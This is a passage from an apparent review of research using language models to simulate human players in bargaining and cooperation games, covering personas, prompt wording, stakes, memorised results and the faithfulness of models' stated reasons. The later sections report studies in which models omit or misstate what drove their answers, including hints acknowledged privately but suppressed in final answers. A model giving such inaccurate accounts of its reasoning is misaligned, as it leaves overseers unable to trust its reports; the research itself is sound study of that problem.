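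Wang and colleagues suggest two remedies, though neither removed the problem. Giving the persona a name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of Black men than the label "Black man" did. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied, but this seems especially unlikely to help in games, since Ferraz and colleagues found that raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 had almost no effect on play in the ultimatum game.

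Another suggestion is to describe how a person behaves instead of naming the person's group. This avoids assuming that group determines behavior, but in a study of fairness it again produces personas that name the trait being studied.

### Trying personas until one fits

Researchers have no standard persona, so they can keep rewriting one until the simulated players behave like people. Suppose a model's average offer is normally distributed across persona wordings, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the human average is 40%. A single wording has about a 10% chance of producing an average within two points of the human one. A researcher who tries twenty unrelated wordings has an 87% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.903²⁰). The persona chosen this way would look human in a published table but might not match human behavior in another game.

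Nothing suggests that the researchers discussed here did this, but their results show how much freedom they had. Ma tested whether 14 characteristics of the persona, the situation and the model's settings affected giving in the direction found in human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched on ten, GPT-4o on two and the smallest model, Phi-3 3.8B, on none. The highest possible score was 12, because Ma found no agreed human direction for two of the characteristics. A researcher could use this one experiment to present Llama as a good surrogate for people or GPT-4o as a very poor one.

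GPT-4o's gifts hardly depended on the persona, so its low score doesn't mean that it did the opposite of what people do. Eleven of its 14 effects were not statistically significant, even with more than 9,500 usable trials. Ma suggests that efforts to remove bias from the model may have caused this. If so, training that makes a chatbot fairer to its users may make it worse at imitating the differences between them. Llama's high score may overstate how closely it resembles people, because Ma counted only the direction of each effect. An effect several times too large would still have counted as a match.

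The situation had more reliable effects than the persona. Ma tested ten models and then added DeepSeek-R1 70B. Nine of the eleven gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game than to one they would not, as people do, but none reproduced the effect that age has on people's giving.

Ferraz and colleagues, whose selfish personas sharply cut the rate of fair offers, provide a stricter test because they had matching human data. They studied the "dark factor", a measure of how readily someone pursues their own interest at others' expense. Their benchmark was 4,166 people who had filled in a questionnaire for this trait and then played a game over how to divide €40. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping €32, and responders accepted or refused an offer of €8.

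Seventeen open models played the same game with personas at five levels of selfishness, from a person who rarely harms others to one who ruthlessly pursues their own interests. In each role, each model played 1,000 times at every level and 1,000 times without a persona. The change shown in the table is the difference in percentage points between the most and least selfish levels.

| Choice | Players | Average over all levels | Change from least to most selfish |
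|---|---|---|---|
| Offering an even split | People | 80.8% | −55.6 |
| Offering an even split | Models | 49.1% | −74.5 |
| Accepting €8 | People | 81.0% | −75.9 |
| Accepting €8 | Models | 80.0% | +6.5 |

As proposers, the models exaggerated by about a third the human pattern in which more selfish people offer even splits less often. The averages don't support Ferraz and colleagues' further conclusion that the models were more selfish overall. The models played equally often at all five levels of selfishness, while most of the people must have been near the unselfish end, since 90% of the least selfish people offered an even split and only 34% of the most selfish did.

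As responders, people and models had almost the same average acceptance rate but followed entirely different decision rules. More selfish people refused the €8 much more often, while the models' acceptance rose from 69% at the lowest level of selfishness to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75% at the highest. A researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that the models were excellent surrogates for people. The models' written justifications would also have been misleading, because what they said about fairness and self-interest changed steadily with the persona even though their acceptance did not.

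Ferraz and colleagues then rewrote the prompts for five of the models to spell out what each level of selfishness implied for the payoffs. As they had predicted, more selfish responders now accepted more often, and the correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. But among people, more selfish responders accept less often. The new prompts, which would have looked like an improvement without human data, moved all five models further from human acceptance rates.

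A system prompt may act like a persona even when it doesn't assign one. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight system prompts on eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One prompt was empty, three were short phrases such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long instructions that companies wrote for their own chatbots. To keep the result from depending on one phrasing of the dictator game, they wrote ten neutral versions and ran each ten times.

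The typical gift was half throughout. The short prompts made little difference except with Mixtral, but DeepSeek's long prompt made several models, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, markedly more generous. Grok's long prompt did the same to some of them, while Claude's had no clear effect. The companies did not write these prompts as personas for a dictator game, but such instructions may cause the same persona to have different effects in different chatbots. Einwiller and colleagues argue that researchers should establish a robust baseline of this kind before adding personas.

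### Personas built from real people

Basing personas on measurements limits researchers' freedom to adjust them. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, used a survey of 1,000 Americans who had made choices for real money. The survey yields 21 measures for each person, including altruism, trust, patience, willingness to take risks and dislike of having less than others. Kitadai and colleagues gave each simulated player one person's results, along with that person's age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test. They also tried a version with only six of the measures and one with no persona.

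The players then divided 100 coins in the ultimatum game. The table gives the Wasserstein distance, in the paper's units, between the models' choices and those of people in another experiment. A lower distance means a closer match.

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 measures | 21 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
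| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Persona prompts made responders behave much more like people. Without a persona, they accepted almost any offer above 20 coins, but with one they became more likely to accept as the offer rose, as people do. Proposers improved less, perhaps because a good offer depends on the responder's likely reaction as well as the proposer's own tastes. Gemini did best with six measures in both roles, so more information wasn't always better.

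The survey measures altruism and the willingness to punish, so these personas also name the traits that the game is meant to reveal. But unlike the "selfless philanthropist", they are based on real people, whose survey answers determined how many altruists there were and how altruistic each one was. The researchers therefore could not add more punishers to improve the fit.

However, the condition without personas is a somewhat weak baseline. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so players without personas had almost no source of variety, and any set of differing personas might have brought the spread closer to the human one.

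This study also can't show whether a simulated player behaves like the person it is based on. The people who took the survey were not the ones who played the ultimatum game, so Kitadai and colleagues could compare only the distributions of simulated and human play.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, could compare individuals because they had data on 522 Koreans in their thirties, who had answered 65 questions about their background, tastes and attitudes. These people had also decided whether they would attend an art exhibition and a concert at the regular price, and then whether they would attend and how much they would pay if they could choose the price. Choosing a price resembles the dictator game in that people decide for themselves how much to hand over, though it is not a bargaining game.

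GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B received each person's answers as a persona and then the same questions in Korean. Each model reproduced all of a person's choices for fewer than 5% of participants. For the concert, the models correctly predicted whether someone would attend at the regular price about 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They named the exact amount of money for between 4% and 22% of participants, depending on the model and the event. This is a harsh standard, since a guess that is slightly off counts as a complete failure.

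Choi and colleagues call the group-level results reasonable. They estimated how each personal characteristic was related to willingness to attend and to pay, among the people and among their simulated counterparts. The two estimates had the same sign for 55% to 66% of the characteristics, not much better than guessing. Agreement rose to between 72% and 86% when the models were given the person's real answers to the earlier questions. But those answers are evidence about the next one, so a forecaster who has only a persona would do worse.

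Choi and colleagues also rewrote the questionnaire answers as life stories, retrieved the most relevant ones for each question, and added worked examples, but none of this produced a significant gain. However, they cite a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which personas based on interviews reproduced people's answers to a social survey with 85% accuracy. Richer material may therefore help, although the result may not carry over from survey answers to decisions that cost people money, such as paying for a ticket.

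Personas built from measurements can bring the distribution of choices closer to the human one, most clearly for responders in the ultimatum game. There is only weak evidence that they predict what a particular person will do with money.

### Controls for a persona study

Every persona study needs a baseline prompt that doesn't mention a role, and preferably several. Without one, nobody can tell whether a fair-minded persona made the model split the money evenly or the model would have done so anyway. Phelps and Russell's three control prompts are a good start, and Einwiller and colleagues' ten wordings show how to keep the result from depending on one phrasing.

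Irrelevant personas are an equally useful control, but much rarer. A researcher could tell the model that it has brown eyes, lives on the third floor and owns a bicycle, using as many words as the real persona. If this changes gifts by 8 percentage points, an 8-point change from telling the model it is a nurse is not evidence that the occupation matters. For personas with many measured traits, the equivalent control is to shuffle each trait separately among the players, which keeps each trait as common as before but breaks up the combinations found in real people.

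To measure the effect of one attribute, researchers should cross it with the others, as in the example of the nurse and the trader. They can also ask the model in separate prompts what it assumes about the person's income or temperament, as Gui and Toubia did with past prices. If the assumed income changes with the stated age, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. Researchers should also report every persona they tried, including the ones that failed.

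Testing on held-out human data is the best protection against adjusting a persona until it fits. The researcher writes and revises personas using one part of the human data, then freezes them and tests them on another part, preferably one that covers a different role or game. A persona that gives the right offers only in the game used to adjust it has not captured much about a person. Ferraz and colleagues' benchmark would suit this well because it contains a personality score and a choice for each participant.

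Predictions about individuals should also be compared with a simple baseline. In that benchmark, 81% of responders accepted the €8, so predicting that everyone would accept is right 81% of the time and requires no information about the participants. A persona that predicts individual responders correctly 75% of the time is less accurate than this baseline, which uses no persona.

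## Wording, imaginary payoffs and games the model has read about

A researcher who uses a baseline prompt still has to decide how to phrase the rules, what to call the moves and how to lay out the results of earlier rounds. Few researchers check whether those decisions affect the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in the prisoner's dilemma and found that layout alone could determine whether a model mostly cooperated or mostly defected.

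### The same instructions in another layout

The May 2026 audit by Ye and colleagues used ten-round games with the usual payoffs. The main model, GPT-5.2, played against either four scripted partners or a copy of itself with the same prompt. The researchers ran each version 30 times and changed one feature at a time.

The first feature was the layout of a short description of the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, which appeared as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The second was the framing of the game, which was neutral in one version, called the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" in another, and described the moves in terms of risk in a third. The third feature was the record of earlier rounds, which appeared as a table or as prose, with or without summary statistics.

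*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a companion study by Ye and colleagues, reports the effects for four models. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
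|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the player's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when given the paragraph and in 23% when given the bulleted list. Against a scripted partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round when given the table than when given the paragraph. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible gap. The model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph.

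The effect was usually bigger when a model played against a copy of itself. Results with the paragraph and the list differed by 27 points on average against the scripts and by 75 points between copies of GPT-5.2, probably because one early defection leads the other copy to defect too. For DeepSeek, the difference was smaller against a copy than against the scripts.

Ye and colleagues may have inflated these figures by counting a reply as a defection when they could not read it after one retry. A layout that produced more garbled replies would then look less cooperative, though this is unlikely to account for 75 points in models that usually follow formatting instructions. The small effect of the history's format is also limited evidence that this format matters little. They tested it with the paragraph, under which copies of GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated, so the history was mostly a record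 of mutual cooperation in every format.

Every version kept the description of a payoff-maximising player, so the audit doesn't show how stable play is under a true baseline prompt. Bin Tareaf used a more neutral starting prompt with small open models and found that layout seldom mattered. Rearranging the same information had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content. But listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can't tell in advance which models will react this way, so the only safeguard is to run several layouts and report all the results.

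### Framing changes what people do, too

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, embedded the prisoner's dilemma in stories. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 stories for each combination of topic, world (real or imaginary) and relationship between the players (allies, enemies or neutral). In one story, the head of the International Monetary Fund chooses between strict and flexible loan terms while the World Bank faces the same choice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama then made each story's decision twice, with the labels of the two options swapped the second time.

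GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%. Llama cooperated in 26% of stories about sport and 75% of those about twenty-first-century world politics. Some of the largest shifts did not show up in the averages. GPT-4o cooperated equally often in real and imaginary worlds overall, but with allies in fifth-century politics it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. Swapping the labels changed 15% of Llama's and Claude's decisions and 21% of GPT-4o's.

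These differences don't all come from wording, because the stories describe the payoffs without numbers. In the loan story, a player who defects alone gains a short-term boost in reputation or influence. A reader might well value that less than the success both institutions enjoy if they cooperate, and for that reader the story isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the apparent sensitivity to context may therefore be a sensible response to a different game.

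People also respond to framing. In an experiment that Varda Liberman and colleagues published in 2004, about two-thirds of players cooperated at first in a prisoner's dilemma called the Community Game, but only about a third did when it was called the Wall Street Game. That gap is wider than the largest framing effect in Ye and colleagues' table. People can reasonably take a game's name into account because it can help them predict how a partner will play, and a model that ignored such cues would be less like them.

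A bulleted list gives no such information. Ye and colleagues make the same distinction in their advice on reporting audits. They say researchers should specify the framing in their claim if the result depends on it, whereas a result that depends on the layout reflects a property of the prompt. Robinson and Burden's finding about swapped labels is a layout effect, and their finding about allies and enemies is a framing effect.

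To resemble people, a model would also have to respond to framing in the same games as they do. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz reported in 2020 that framing changed people's choices in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game. Giving a model the same framings in both games would show whether its choices follow the same pattern.

### Money that nobody pays

Human participants in these experiments are usually paid, but models never are, and researchers have handled this difference in opposite ways. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) copies a human experiment but drops its conversion of points into money, on the grounds that models need no incentive to play. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people played for points, but the researchers told the models they were playing for cents, to give them an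 incentive.

Stating the stake in a prompt shows how the outcomes compare, which is enough to work out the best move. It also makes the prompt resemble text about people dealing with sums of that size, which may be why some models offered a smaller share of $10,000 than of $10 in the ultimatum game.

Multiplying every payoff by the same amount shouldn't change the choices of a player who only wants as many points as possible. If defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, multiplying both by ten leaves defecting ahead, 50 to 30. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had models with cooperative or selfish personas play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties to be kept low. They multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties got smaller, Mistral Large defected less, and Claude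 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude, playing in Vietnamese with the smallest penalties, misread the numbers and tried to collect penalties. An apparent response to the stakes may therefore come partly from misreading decimals.

A person who gives away $5 has $5 less to spend, but a model that writes "5" loses nothing, however large the stake stated in the prompt. Researchers can still measure how a model's choices change when giving reduces its payoff, as Chen did by letting models keep the points they didn't give away. The result shows how a model trades one number in the prompt against another, which helps predict how it will bargain on somebody's behalf. It isn't evidence that the model would give up its own money for fairness, because it has no money.

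People sometimes play for imaginary money as well. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that payment most often left average performance unchanged but tended to make people less generous. Forsythe and colleagues, for example, found that dictators gave less when the money was real. This may be because giving away imaginary money makes a good impression and costs nothing.

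This affects the choice of human benchmark. The pooled ultimatum offers, for instance, all come from experiments with real money. When GPT-4 gave away exactly half as dictator, it may have been closer to people dividing imaginary money than to people dividing real money. Adding a group of unpaid people would remove this mismatch. A researcher could also tell the model in one version that the money is real and in another that it is imaginary. If the model gave less when told the money was real, it would have learned how people's actions differ from what they say they would do, though it would still have nothing at stake.

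### Playing the game or remembering it

Many textbooks, papers and blog posts describe the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, and much of that writing is probably in the models' training text. A model that offers 40% in the ultimatum game may have some concern for fairness, may have worked out what a responder would accept, or may be repeating a figure for human offers from its training text.

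The sharpest dispute about this concerns the naming game, in which two players at a time each choose a label and score if their labels match. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in 2025 that whole populations of models, playing in random pairs, settled on a single label without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may already have learned from their training data how such games end. They gave 14 models the original instructions, ten times each, and asked what theory the set-up resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would finish. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the label that had worked. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge on one label.

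The objection concerns what a choice can reveal. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if the two predict different things:

odds after = odds before × P(choice | recall) / P(choice | reasoning)

In an ordinary ultimatum game, a 40% offer is about equally likely whether the model is recalling published results or reasoning about the game, so the offer barely changes the odds between the two explanations. Repeating the game a thousand times doesn't help if both explanations predict the same offers.

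In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that recognising the game would not have produced their result. When asked, the models answered that they had a single partner, and with a single partner it is best to stick to the first label that works. If every pair did that, different pairs would settle on different labels and the population would never agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues had also added small groups of players who always chose a label other than the established one, and these minorities overturned the conventions. A model that was repeating the outcome it had read about would have kept the existing convention.

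The reply is fairly convincing for naming games, where any label will do and the literature has no particular answer to copy. But the ultimatum game has a famous result, and Flint Ashery and colleagues concede in a footnote that training text may prevent a fair test of it. When they asked models about that game in informal trials in early 2024, most said they had based their choices on existing research. Such statements are weak evidence of what produced a choice, but it is plausible here that the models were drawing on published results.

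People can learn from research too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts in coordination games. But experimenters can recruit people who have never studied economics, and they can't easily find a capable model that has never read any.

### What the tests for recall rule out

Renaming the moves is the easiest precaution. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* calls them blue and yellow and never mentions prisoners. If a model still cooperates, the appeal of the word "cooperate" can't be the reason. The model may still recognise the game from its payoffs, and Barrie and Törnberg doubt that even strange symbols would prevent this.

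The models Robinson and Burden tested often recognised the prisoner's dilemma in stories that gave no numerical payoffs. Their choices varied as much from story to story when they had named the game as when they had not, so a model can recognise a game without repeating a fixed answer. Asking a model whether it knows the game, as Barrie and Törnberg did, therefore shows only that the model could be relying on recall.

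Changing the payoffs tests recall directly if it makes the remembered answer a bad one. Bin Tareaf did this by paying responders 40 points for refusing an offer in the ultimatum game. Only offers between 30 and 40 are informative, because a responder would refuse less than 30 and accept more than 40 whether it relied on memory or on the payoffs. Suppose that a responder who remembers the usual human limit of about a third accepts an offer of 37 with a probability of 90%, and one who follows the payoffs accepts it with a probability of 10%. Seeing a model accept 37 then multiplies the odds of recall by nine, while seeing it accept 45 barely changes them. In Bin Tareaf's original design, where models faced offers made by copies of themselves, seven of nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40. Researchers who change the payoffs without also controlling the offers may therefore run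 a test that can't detect recall.

In a similar test of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, three of ten models defected in the final round even though the payoffs gave them no reason to. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, and textbooks explain why they should, so the models seem to have copied the habit from there.

An unfamiliar game would be better still, and Barrie and Törnberg see it as one possible solution, but it is hard to carry out. The game has to be new in substance and not just in its cover story, so there will be no existing data on how people play it. Once researchers put those data online, later models may be trained on them. They would therefore have to test both people and models before publishing anything, and write a new game for the next generation of models.

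Scripted partners and histories rule out a memorised sequence of moves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related argument from prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which models adapted to opponents that could not have appeared in any published contest. This rules out recall of particular matches, but a model could still remember tit for tat, which is described in textbooks and works against new opponents, and apply it to whatever its partner does. A harder test would combine a scripted partner with payoffs under which tit for tat does badly.

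A model can pass all these tests without resembling people. DeepSeek's R1-Distill moved its threshold to 40, which showed that it wasn't reciting the human limit, but a player with no concern for fairness would have done exactly the same. Someone would have to offer people the same 40 points to find out whether the shift is human-like.

### How often a prompt gives the experiment away

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. It sets six conditions for drawing conclusions about people from groups of models, and their initials spell PIMMUR. The players should have varied backgrounds (profile), affect one another (interaction) and remember earlier events (memory). The prompt should not push them towards the expected result (minimal control), and they should not be able to work out what the experiment is about (unawareness).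 Researchers should compare the results with data from people, not just with a theory (realism).

By this count, 91.1% of the studies broke at least one condition and only 14 met all six. The table shows the percentage of studies that met the last three conditions, leaving out studies that did not provide enough information.

| Type of study | Minimal control | Unawareness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
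| Ultimatum, dictator and other bargaining games | 57.1% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 54.2% | 29.2% | 36.0% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 57.9% | 10.5% | 29.6% |
| All 576 studies | 46.7% | 37.7% | 36.1% |

To judge whether models would be unaware of a study's purpose, the reviewers showed each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was. A study failed if at least three models identified its purpose, and every bargaining study the reviewers could check failed.

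The 91.1% figure is less serious than it looks, because the rules count any single-round study as a breach of memory and any study without personas or roles as a breach of profile. A one-shot ultimatum game with a baseline prompt would fail on both, even though researchers need that design to learn how a model plays by default. The unawareness figures have a different weakness, which is that models from 2026 judged prompts that researchers had often written for much older models. GPT-5.6 Terra's ability to recognise an ultimatum game doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 could. In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, older models recognised the experiment 50.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the newer models in the full review. The papers also differed, so the change of models may not fully explain the increase.

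The best evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from a repeat of an experiment on friendship. The theory behind the experiment predicts that groups of three will settle into patterns such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom, the models often cited the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of groups ended up in a predicted pattern, compared with 34.4% when the models had to infer the relationships from conversation. A separate comparison suggested that hiding the theory caused most of the drop, since conversation alone made hardly any difference. But models that have to infer who their friends are may get it wrong, which would break up the pattern without any change in motive.

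None of the five experiments the reviewers repeated was a bargaining game, so the size of the effect on ultimatum offers is still unknown. They suggest measuring it with models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. Text from before 1950 includes plenty about haggling, charity and revenge, but nothing about the ultimatum experiments that began in 1982. If a model trained only on that text could follow the instructions well enough to play, and still offered about 40%, it could not have got the number from the published results.

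## Stated reasons and internal mechanisms

Suppose a model offers another player half of $10 and writes that an even split is fair. A concern for fairness may have produced the offer, or the model may have arrived at $5 some other way and added the explanation people usually give. If fairness decided the offer, replacing that reason with a different one should change the amount. The model should also offer half in other games where the same reason applies, such as one where the other player can't refuse. Likewise, a model that gives its reputation as the reason for helping someone should help less when nobody will find out.

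### The reasons models gave for their offers

Araujo and Uhlig had each model write its reason before the amounts so they could compare the two. The models mostly brought up fairness as a way to avoid rejection. In many replies, they treated refusal as the main danger and gave money away to guard against it, especially when they noted that the responder's preferences were unknown. This generosity was strategic, though described as fairness, and the strategy was often poor. In one reply, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to be sure of getting something. Yet when Mistral was the responder, its demands averaged a little under half, so $5 would usually have been enough for a player like itself.

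Many models moved away from an even split when the sum or the type of opponent changed, but still used the same fairness language. A reason given for both even and uneven offers can't explain why a model chose one over the other.

Some replies misused game theory. They called the ultimatum game zero-sum, although a rejection costs both players money, or appealed to tit for tat, which needs a second round. Araujo and Uhlig also object to replies that called a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Such a split can be one if the responder's strategy is to reject anything below $9, because offering $9 is then the proposer's best move and the responder can't do better by changing strategy. Theorists usually exclude such equilibria because they depend on a threat that a responder who only wanted money would never carry out.

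Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale shows how a model frames and justifies an offer, but doesn't reliably show that a coherent calculation produced the offer. They depart from this warning when they conclude from the rationales that models hardly ever copied their answers from published experiments, since a model could repeat a familiar number without mentioning where it came from.

Other researchers have counted types of argument. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, had a language model sort CoopEval's written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. In public goods games, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that became more cooperative were 63 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than agents that became less cooperative, which more often cited Nash equilibrium or the benefits of free riding. This is a correlation, so the arguments may have led to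 the contributions, or something else may have produced both. Stated reasons also do not always match behavior. The justifications given by Ferraz and colleagues' ultimatum responders followed the persona's selfishness, but their acceptance rates did not.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. To test this, they need to know the real cause, which is simplest when they introduce it themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

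When Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve reasoning models that anyone can download. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. The measurement is also imprecise, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 replies gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

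Using a keyword search, Young also found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it, though final answers may also leave things out because they are short. Either way, reasons given in a final answer, like those Araujo and Uhlig collected, are probably less complete than the private reasoning.

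A hint test shows only whether the reasoning leaves something out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds a test of whether the model uses its reasoning at all, by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In the ultimatum game, a researcher could stop a model after it has written that the responder may reject a low offer, change this to say the responder will accept any offer, and let the model continue. If the model still offers half, fear of rejection was not the reason for its offer.

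Simple games may be a bad place to look for faithful reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on one. Splitting $10 takes little working out, so a model may not need the reasoning it writes. Writing out the steps can still affect the choice. GPT-4o cooperated much less when Li and Shirado had it do so, though their result doesn't show which of the stated reasons mattered.

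### Using an explanation to predict the next choice

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that if an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. Most questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and some posed moral dilemmas. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. They then picked a second question from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the second question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 question pairs.

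The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the predictors were right less often with the explanations than without them.

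Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. But even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected, and between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

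GPT-5.2 gave one of those misleading explanations in a dilemma about a car. Driving straight on would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, giving as its reason the principle of not intervening when the numbers on both sides are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. It spared the women both times, so the principle can't account for both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

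The method would suit bargaining games well. A model that explains an even split by saying that both players deserve the same should still offer half when the stake is ten times larger. By that standard, many of the fairness rationales in the ultimatum game would predict the next offer poorly. An explanation that passed the test would still be weaker evidence than finding the cause of the choice, because an explanation can predict a choice without describing how the model made it.

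Models can also learn to report what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between things like flats and loans on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had randomly generated preferences, for instance about how much ceiling height matters. The training examples showed these preferences only through choices. When asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, GPT-4o gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices implied. The untrained model's answers correlated at only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result. Training the model to report weights for half of the people raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. Researchers could use the same design to give a model a known dislike of inequality and test whether it reports that dislike accurately.

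### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have also planted causes in experiments on people. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected.

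Position can similarly affect a language model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option in every worked example was in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place on new questions and gave other reasons for their choice, without mentioning the pattern.

Misreporting is therefore not evidence that a model is unlike a person or that the two share a process. A model learns to explain choices from text in which people explain theirs, so it can give the reasons people usually give without having the process that leads people to give them. Plunkett and colleagues do cite work showing that people can sometimes describe their own decisions accurately.

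This also limits what researchers can learn by comparing the wording of explanations. Ma (2024) found that models' reasoning in the dictator game did not consistently contain the textual markers of human decision-making. Even if it had, this would have shown only that models and people describe their choices in similar ways.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can examine a model's internal state instead of relying on its explanations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, processes text in 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because many concepts share the same numbers.

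A sparse autoencoder is a second network that untangles them. It learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features from a much larger stock, and then to rebuild the original list from those features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of numbers, each d is a fixed pattern that stands for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. "Sparse" means that nearly all the f values are zero at any one time. Similarly, a musician can write down a chord, heard as a single sound, as three or four of the 88 notes on a piano. The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so researchers work out afterwards what each one represents from the text that activates it or the words it makes more likely.

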